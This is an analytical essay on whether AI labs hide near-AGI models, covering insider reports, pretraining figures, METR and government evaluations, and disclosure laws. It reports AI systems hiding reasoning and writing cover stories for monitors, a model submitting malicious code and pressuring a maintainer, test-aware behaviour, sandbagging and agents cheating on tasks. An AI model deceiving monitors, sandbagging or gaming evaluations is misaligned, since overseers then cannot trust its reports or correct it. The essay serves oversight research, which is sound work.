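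Greg Brockman made his AGI claim in September, when it no longer had any contractual effect. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman may well have been sincere, but six months earlier, experts would have had to check a formal claim, and OpenAI would have gained or lost money on the result.

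### What became of earlier claims

In November 2023, the week OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman after firing him, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board about a project called Q*. Some people at the company reportedly thought it might be a breakthrough toward AGI, although it could so far do only school mathematics. Many outsiders took this as a sign that OpenAI had secretly built something close to AGI.

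There was an important advance behind the rumor. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates it to mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made him confident OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Pachocki and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, ten months after the rumor. It was much better than earlier models at some things, including mathematics, but nowhere near AGI by most definitions.

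A year after Q*, leaks suggested that progress was slowing. Employees who had tested Orion, the model expected to become GPT-5, reportedly found that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, concluded that progress had stalled. The testers' reports fit figures that OpenAI published two years later, which show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the essay was wrong about AI progress as a whole, because reasoning models were already improving fast through methods other than pretraining.

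In a March 2026 memo to staff, Altman described a "very strong" model, but nobody can check the claim because he named no task the model would do and no test it would pass. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within the next six months, and either would fit the description, as would almost any new model from a leading lab.

OpenAI has also set its own goal, decided what would count as reaching it and announced that it had succeeded. In autumn 2025, Altman set a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026. On September 6, OpenAI said it had reached that goal, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's own records from October show agents succeeding at 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. It is unclear whether that is good enough for an intern.

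Two days later, OpenAI made two claims about unreleased models. Axios reported that one model, more powerful than Astra, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI also told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Mathematicians can check a proof, but the second claim was largely a forecast, because the training run was 11 days old and such runs usually take weeks or months.

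Only the Q* and Orion reports were specific enough to compare with what followed. Both were broadly right about what staff had seen, but two cases prove very little, since a source that is right half the time would be right about both a quarter of the time. Both cases are also famous, and nobody keeps a list of the exciting internal results that came to nothing. Outsiders misread both reports, taking the Q* research result for AGI and the disappointing Orion model for a limit on AI progress.

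Altman forecast that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. Outsiders will find this hard to check, because it depends on what he chooses to call AGI.

### What two dozen sources told Axios

On November 24, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published the broadest set of insider claims about unreleased models so far. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that:

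- both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have released
- many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely
- the models have been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests
- the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

According to Mills, staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Insiders disagree about whether researchers can solve the control problem.

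None of this amounts to a claim that either lab has AGI. Mills writes that internal models have "yet to cross" the threshold of far surpassing human intellect in virtually every field. That threshold is much higher than most definitions of AGI require, so a model could fall short of it and still match people across most intellectual work. But if staff had been using a system that could replace most of them, it would be odd for so many sources to talk about its power without saying so.

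The article gives no benchmark scores for the models and no estimate in months of how far ahead they are. "Far more powerful" could describe a lead of a year, or of only a few months when progress is fast. Reports from Anthropic's staff have been a poor guide before, since anyone who took the twelvefold productivity figure from their poll as a measure of the company's progress would have been badly misled.

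Two dozen people are also fewer than two dozen independent witnesses, because colleagues at a lab see the same demonstrations and discuss them with each other. Even if only 1% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held the most alarmed view, there would be 53 of them who could talk to a reporter. Mills says the belief is widespread but doesn't give a number.

The companies' replies make the main claim more credible. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. As Mills quotes them, neither spokesperson disputed that much stronger models exist. A company about to sell shares might like investors to believe that, but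 Anthropic had already sold its shares, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that they fell below their offer price before the market opened that day. A price fall on one morning can have many causes, but it doesn't support the idea that alarm is good for business.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Testimony under oath would be far more useful than the article if members of Congress asked for details, such as which tests the models had passed and which jobs they now did.

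### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Coxon spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8, he announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He also believed that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build this technology.

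He wrote little about how capable the unreleased models are, but his claim that the labs' systems "will soon be superhuman" implies that they weren't yet. He had been a pretraining researcher at two of the leading labs, so until he left he would have been unusually well placed to know if either was hiding an AGI. He had also just quit his job and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so he had little reason to keep such a secret for them.

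Former staff can speak more freely because their employer can't dismiss them. But those who resign in protest are, almost by definition, the most worried, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. At the latest rate of progress measured by METR, the time horizon of the best models more than triples within six months. Current staff have up-to-date knowledge, but they also have salaries, shares and colleagues to consider, and they may have persuaded themselves that the work is justified.

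A current employee who says something awkward for the company is therefore a particularly good witness. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, so the concern isn't confined to the few who quit.

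These are mainly opinions about the future of AI. Someone can think superintelligence is likely within ten years while working with models that still can't run a small shop. Hubinger's 10% is compatible with almost any view of what Anthropic has today.

Staff speak in generalities partly because of legal constraints. In 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of using restrictive non-disparagement agreements to silence people who left, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024). Several others still at the company endorsed their open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The law does little for an engineer who wants to tell a newspaper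 that a model is very good at accounting, because that is not a catastrophic risk. The lack of documents behind insiders' claims is therefore only weak evidence that the claims are false.

### How much more employees know

Employees may know less than outsiders imagine. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research guesses that an AI company's private information would be as useful to him as a crystal ball that sees two and a half months into the future. This was his median guess after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but before it released a public version. Company staff he asked gave similar answers.

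Shlegeris gives several reasons for such a low figure. Employees learn their own company's secrets but hear about competitors' work only when everyone else does. Labs also keep some projects secret from most of their staff. He thinks being a technical employee probably closes more than half, but not all, of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive. Labs had also been releasing models soon after finishing them, so insiders did not stay ahead for long. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and Shlegeris doubted that the company could still wait that long.

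His estimate needs two adjustments before anyone applies it to AGI. He was estimating the value of information that helps make AI safe, and he ranked details of alignment training above early knowledge of what models can do. He is also much better informed than most outsiders, because he talks to lab researchers all the time and some of them tell him things that seem like leaks, so the gap for an ordinary newspaper reader must be larger.

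If the two and a half months were entirely a lead in capability, they would raise a 27-hour time horizon to about 44 hours, at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. A lead of that size fits the estimate of one to three months for Anthropic's Model 2 in July, but it fits less well with the "far more powerful" models that Mills's sources described in November. Either the gap widened during the year, or staff used strong language to describe a few months of rapid progress.

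Shlegeris expected the gap to widen eventually. Competition forces labs to release models, but a company that pulls ahead because AI is speeding up its research can delay its releases. Its staff may also gossip less. He worries that AI companies could be most secretive when information matters most. The labs' behavior since then, including Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 and OpenAI's to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, suggests that the gap may have begun to widen.

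### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures from Pachocki that labs normally keep secret. They show how well the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onward, predict text after pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that this measure, called perplexity, tracks the underlying intelligence that later training draws out. He wants labs to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross those limits until they can monitor AI better.

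A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = exp(log-perplexity).

Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a three-token sequence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, which average 0.92, so the perplexity is about 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives 0.5 all three times, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is exactly 2.

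The first of these imaginary models scores close to GPT-4, and the second scores in the range where Pachocki expects the next "transformative capabilities". The table assumes natural logarithms, which are standard in machine learning. Its last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, a kind of average that can be calculated exactly from the log-perplexity.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
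|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next range | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

GPT-4's score differs by seven percentage points from that of a model that could settle questions mathematicians had thought about for years, and nobody could have guessed that difference in ability from the scores. Pachocki, the lab's chief scientist, says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and that he doesn't know what the next ones will be. So even he can't use perplexity to tell how far away AGI is.

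The figures let outsiders check whether OpenAI's pretraining has sped up. thezvi describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model, which gives outsiders a rare measurement of an unreleased system. Pachocki attributes the steep progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. METR, by contrast, attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. The companies may differ, but OpenAI's account suggests that a lab can accelerate sharply without AI causing most of the speed-up.

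Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's scores. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. Microsoft has access to that sample and uses the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With OpenAI's permission, it reported its own model's score, which was about the same as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that another company can use the test, but Microsoft didn't recheck OpenAI's models, and it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

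Other labs split text differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose one model divides a file into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.90 per token, for a total of 225, and another divides it into 200 tokens at 1.00, for a total of 200. The second model predicted the file better despite its worse score per token. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total by bytes instead, since every lab would count the same number of them. The same problem may affect OpenAI's own chart, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The small sample is another worry. Toby Ord, who also questioned METR's fit for Anthropic, suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact, and thezvi notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

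Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. It barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reasoning training transformed what the models could do. Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses.

Even so, the disclosure is more useful than most company statements about unreleased models. It contains numbers that results from later models could contradict, and it gave competitors information that OpenAI would rather have kept. But OpenAI also stood to gain from publishing, because limits based on perplexity would bind its competitors too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed no first limit and no date. thezvi wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, even if the scores can't be compared across companies at first, because he thinks the trend within each company's models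 matters most. Publishing will be easier for Anthropic after December 14.

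## What outside evaluators are shown

Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's perplexity figures because only OpenAI can measure them. Evaluators with access to a lab can run their own tests, sometimes on models that no customer has used. How much anyone can infer about AGI from the results depends on what the lab lets the evaluators see.

### Five levels of access

The lowest level of access is the website or programming interface that customers use. This is enough to test whether a model on sale meets a given definition of AGI, since an evaluator can give the model a job and see whether it can do it. The evaluator can publish the result without anyone's permission. But the public version may refuse some tasks, as GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and testing it reveals nothing about what other systems the lab has.

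The next level is early access, in which a lab gives evaluators a model before release, so they can test the lab's claims about how big an advance it is. METR had this kind of access to Claude Mythos Preview. *METR*, hugobowne's summary of part of Anthropic's system card, reports that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement the insights Mythos found. But the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, did too little to test its hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions, faults that anyone claiming it could replace a researcher would have had to explain.

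Early access doesn't help outsiders evaluate a model that the lab never plans to sell. Anthropic hadn't put its unreleased Model 2 through its full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An evaluator given access only before launches might never have heard of the model.

A third level is access to the model's raw reasoning, which labs usually hide from customers or show only in summary. It helps an evaluator judge whether a test score reflects real ability, since a model may fail because it isn't trying or pass by cheating. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning in 2025, and METR (2025) used it to identify cheating and to show that deliberate underperformance was unlikely.

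The fourth level, access to the best unreleased model, lets an evaluator directly test the claim that a lab has something close to AGI in-house. But the result depends on which model the lab provides. The lab could finish a better model days after handing one over, or overlook one that only a single team uses.

Evaluators with access to internal data and staff can spot such gaps more easily, because they can check the model they were given against the lab's records of what it has trained. Records and interviews can also help answer questions that testing a model can't settle, such as whether research is speeding up and whether it could continue at the same pace without the researchers.

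An evaluator may get this last kind of access without the others. METR's staff spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and learned how Models 3 and 4 had scored on Anthropic's tests, but they couldn't run their own tasks on either model.

### The best internal models at four companies

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, including unreleased ones, between February 16 and March 16. METR could also see the models' raw reasoning. The companies told METR how their staff used AI and how quickly the AI was improving. METR mainly wanted to know whether AI agents inside the labs could escape human control, but it first had to find out what the agents could do.

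METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence on ability, which included six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Where progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or making code run faster, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could do this for programs that would take people weeks. Agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

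METR's tests are the best direct evidence against a hidden AGI in early 2026, because they covered models that four leading companies had in-house. These internal models had much the same strengths and weaknesses as the public ones. A system that is weak at strategic judgement is unlikely to outperform people at most paid work, which is the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter. However, METR chose its challenges to measure danger, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary office work such as bookkeeping or scheduling.

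The terms of the exercise weaken the evidence somewhat. Until a company approved the use of its nonpublic information, it could leave without METR announcing that it had taken part. Four companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth joined and then left. A company that wanted to hide a startling model would have had the strongest reason to leave.

Companies could also redact or anonymize nonpublic information about themselves. METR promised to point out only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It said that nothing else the companies had removed was important to those conclusions. But a detail that is unimportant to METR's conclusions about rogue agents could still matter to someone judging how close a lab is to AGI.

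METR was frank about the compromises it made to stay on good terms with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. As a result, although METR's staff had tested the best models of four rivals within the same month, the public didn't learn which company was ahead or by how much.

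The results also became outdated quickly. METR published them on May 19, about nine weeks after the assessment ended. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by half in nine weeks and about fivefold between mid-March and early December. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### What Anthropic showed METR and what it removed

METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, had different terms. thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic offered "unprecedented access to internal data", including forecasts of how a future model would perform. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believed they knew as much as anyone at the company about measuring AI's effect on research.

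Their help probably made the assessment better, but METR also relied on the people it was assessing to interpret some of the evidence. METR and Anthropic had agreed beforehand on the scope of the interviews, which was wide but excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

In return for the access, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from METR's report. METR kept the right to describe its level of access, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

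| | Frontier Risk Report | Assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment period | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | August 12 to October 29, 2026 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Unreleased models | METR could test them and read their reasoning | METR saw scores, sample tasks and answers |
| Internal evidence | Information on capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress | Extensive records, surveys and about 15 interviews |
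| Redactions | Nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Claim it can test | Whether the best internal models could do particular tasks | Whether progress was speeding up, and why |

In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR wrote that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Infobae reports that METR acknowledged that it had not achieved transparency about the evidence, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret some of the data. Readers of the public version have less evidence to go on than those researchers did.

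Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they protected commercially sensitive details and avoided giving rivals a roadmap that would speed their progress and worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and that Anthropic was still weighing whether it had made the right choice.

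The argument about rivals is plausible, since they would gain a lot from a document explaining how one lab doubled its pace. But the argument for hiding a lab's methods gets stronger as those methods become more powerful, so outsiders should expect the heaviest redactions when a lab is closest to AGI. The argument is weaker for figures that don't reveal any method. According to ETV Bharat, METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and it is hard to see how a rival could build anything from a more precise estimate.

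METR has sometimes accepted Anthropic's redactions. In October 2025 it reviewed the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work, and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). For a similar report on Opus 4.6 the following March, it read the original and assessed the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Readers have good reason to trust a redacted report when an evaluator has read the original and vouches for the cuts. METR's complaint in November is more credible because it had vouched for Anthropic's redactions before.

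### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), get access to the labs' models through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covering major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. CAISI also tests models without their developers' help. In September 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek's downloadable models with American ones, and found the American models better on almost every benchmark.

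Government testers can also work with models that the public never gets. In July 2026 the UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the invitation-only version of Fable 5, with internet access and with its hacking safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, and published its investigation in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

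The institutes concentrate on dangerous abilities and safeguards, so their published work is only indirect evidence about AGI. A model that can break into a company's network might still be unable to run that company's payroll. Their reports are most useful for correcting a lab's account of a particular skill, because officials can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

Government evaluators' results aren't entirely independent of METR's. METR says it is a partner of the UK institute, belongs to the US institute's consortium and gives technical help to the European AI Office. At least one government unit uses Hawk, the software METR built for running evaluations at scale. Sharing tools saves effort, but evaluators who rely on the same methods may make the same mistakes.

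### How a test can miss what a model can do

An evaluator can have the right model and still underestimate it. Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's full ability in a test by giving it suitable tools, instructions, time and memory, and it can change the result a great deal. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with the other. An evaluator given an unreleased model for a month might have time to build only the equivalent of the weaker harness, and would then report that the model was mediocre at learning new games.

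The developer usually knows best how to get good results from its own model, so an evaluator may need its help. That creates a conflict of interest, because a lab preparing for a launch wants the highest possible score, while a lab trying to avoid restrictions on a dangerous model might be happy with a low one.

Saturated tests cause trouble however much access an evaluator has. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At METR's latest doubling time, the difference between those two figures is

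3.6 × log₂(66/5) ≈ 13 months of progress.

So METR could test the model itself and still not measure its ability to within a year. Anthropic has more access to its models than any outsider, and it had the same problem with its own tests in August. METR's newer, harder tasks help for a while, but at the current pace models will soon be too capable for those tasks to measure.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The UK institute replayed its July scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were in a test. The drop in attacks may reflect better behavior or only better detection of tests. Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem for claims about safety than for claims about ability, because a model that recognizes a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, and recognizing the test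 might even increase its effort.

A model that knows it is being tested could hide an ability by choosing to do badly. Researchers led by the UK institute studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the underperforming models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

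Those models underperformed because people had trained them to. METR's evidence from GPT-5's reasoning suggested that the model was not underperforming in ordinary use, though GPT-5 is now old. Anyone relying on such evidence also needs to know that the written reasoning reflects how the model solves the problem. METR found in early 2026 that the most capable internal models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, and the companies said they hadn't deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. Both points make the reasoning more trustworthy, although either could change with the next generation of models.

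If a model hid its ability from everyone, its developer wouldn't know it had AGI either. A more practical worry is that a lab knows ways to get better performance from a model and doesn't share them all with the evaluator. Training the model on a few examples would help uncover this extra ability, but the evaluator would need permission to train the model as well as question it. METR doesn't list such permission among the things the four companies gave it.

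Evaluators can overestimate models too. METR found that agents had cheated in several seemingly successful runs of long tasks. Anyone who saw only the final answers would have credited those agents with work they hadn't done.

### Claude's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic has also tried using its own model as a reviewer. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web. In a 24-minute review, the model was asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew.

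Claude began by declaring a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the draft candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms, which Anthropic published:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
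- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a version with fewer details.

Claude also disclosed that senior people had argued over whether to raise the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

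The second criticism matters for judging how close a model is to AGI, because leaked tests can inflate its scores. An outside evaluator given a table of internal scores would need to know which tests had leaked, and would have little chance of finding out without access to the company's records.

Claude could search more of the company's records in 24 minutes than a visiting evaluator could read in weeks, and its criticisms were specific and unflattering. But Anthropic trained Claude, decided what it could see and chose to publish its review. Outsiders can't tell whether Claude would have flagged a more serious omission, or whether Anthropic would have published that criticism. The Next Web points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can demand an outside audit of these reports and hadn't asked for one.

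Neither Claude nor a human auditor can find what a company never recorded. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters hadn't run for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

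### Whether evaluators can afford to offend the labs

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It does accept free access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors cover its remaining costs. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. METR could buy a good deal of computing power with that money, so a lab probably could not use the free tokens to put pressure on it.

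But METR can't buy access to an unreleased model. It lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could still test their public models, but it would lose the evidence that makes its work unusual. One reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

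METR replies that it stands by its conclusions and that its terms are improving. Under some earlier arrangements, it had to submit reports to companies for approval. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the final publication, although they controlled their own nonpublic information. They received a draft a week beforehand, and METR made only minor changes in response.

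METR has also publicly criticized what Anthropic's February and August risk reports said about automated research. Anthropic had given METR the access it needed to make both criticisms, and it continued to cooperate after the first.

This record makes it unlikely that METR would knowingly publish something false to please a lab. Omissions are a more realistic worry, because METR has admitted to some. Readers can therefore put considerable weight on what METR says it found, but much less on its silence. For example, METR has said it avoids comparing labs' internal models, so if it doesn't mention that one is far ahead of the others, that is weak evidence that none is.

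*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, calls on Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory. If evaluators had a legal right of access, a lab could no longer threaten to withdraw its invitation. Labs would still worry about their secrets getting out, sometimes with good reason. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they hadn't reached any sensitive information. An evaluator that held the training methods of four rival labs would be a very attractive target.

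### Evaluators inside the labs

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading labs, and named METR as a suitable choice. Sam Altman said he supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic has made embedded evaluators part of what it calls its commitment to pacing the frontier. McCandlish said the arrangement was separate from METR's 11-week assessment. It is also separate from the outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under a White House accord.

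Two labs have let outside evaluators work inside them for short periods. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and METR published the results in March. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did similar work at OpenAI for three weeks, and the results came out in October. The evaluators found vulnerabilities at both companies that the companies hadn't known about. Both visits tested monitoring rather than the models' capabilities, but they show that a lab can let outsiders look for faults and publish some of what they find.

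An evaluator based permanently at a lab could learn several things that visiting evaluators miss. They could find out about a new model within a week, without waiting for the next risk report, then set it tasks and ask the engineers whether it was really the best they had. They could also watch what happened when staff tried to hand over a whole project to a model, which bears more directly on the question of AGI than any benchmark score.

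Evaluators who work alongside the lab's staff for a year may come to share the staff's assumptions or hope to be hired by the lab. Without the right to publish, their work would mainly inform the lab. METR's problem at Anthropic was that it couldn't publish most of its best evidence, and permanent access wouldn't have changed that.

The labs could agree to let embedded evaluators publish monthly answers to a few fixed questions. The evaluators might state whether the lab has finished a model that is clearly better than its best public one, how many months ahead it is, and whether the lab's research would slow down if its researchers stopped work. A rival could not learn how to build anything from these answers. The agreement would also have to forbid labs from withdrawing quietly, so that the public would know in which month a lab stopped its evaluators from answering.

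## What labs must disclose by law about unreleased models

Evaluators have tested unreleased models only with the labs' permission, which a lab can withdraw. A legal duty to disclose would be harder to avoid. If a lab trained a system close to AGI and used it only for its own work, whom would it have to tell, when, and in how much detail?

As of December 2026, California imposes the clearest duty. A lab with an unreleased model close to artificial general intelligence would have to send a state office a confidential summary of its risk assessments, normally within three months. The lab wouldn't have to describe the model's capabilities in the summary or tell the public that the model existed. A similar law in New York takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's rules are more detailed, but it is unclear how far they apply to a model that never goes on sale.

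### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The middle estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training run is nearly seven times the operations threshold, so a lab would need a nearly sevenfold gain in efficiency to train a comparable model that the law doesn't cover.

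Under the law, a lab "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. It must then publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, which can be an ordinary system card. Access for a few selected customers counts as deployment, but access mainly for evaluation doesn't. A lab could therefore let METR test its best internal model without having to publish a report.

Two duties cover internal use. The lab must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses internally. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

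The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The definition doesn't cover the ability to do most people's jobs. A lab could therefore have a system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and truthfully report only that the risk from internal use remained low.

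Labs may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the originals for five years. The summaries for officials are exempt from California's public-records law, and only staff who need to know may read them. The office may pass reports of safety incidents and whistleblowers' complaints to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries.

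The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI, with annualized revenue of $50 billion, takes in that much about every 11 minutes. The law may have more effect by holding labs to their own promises, because a lab must comply with the framework it publishes. If a lab promises in its framework to report publicly on internal models, California's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The lab can drop the promise, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

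### New York and the EU

New York's governor signed the final version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act follows SB 53 closely but is somewhat stricter. Labs need the state's agreement to report less often than every three months. Large developers must register every two years, and officials may share the summaries of internal risk with other government bodies. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The Department of Financial Services, which will run the system, can consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask about capabilities without a new law. The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

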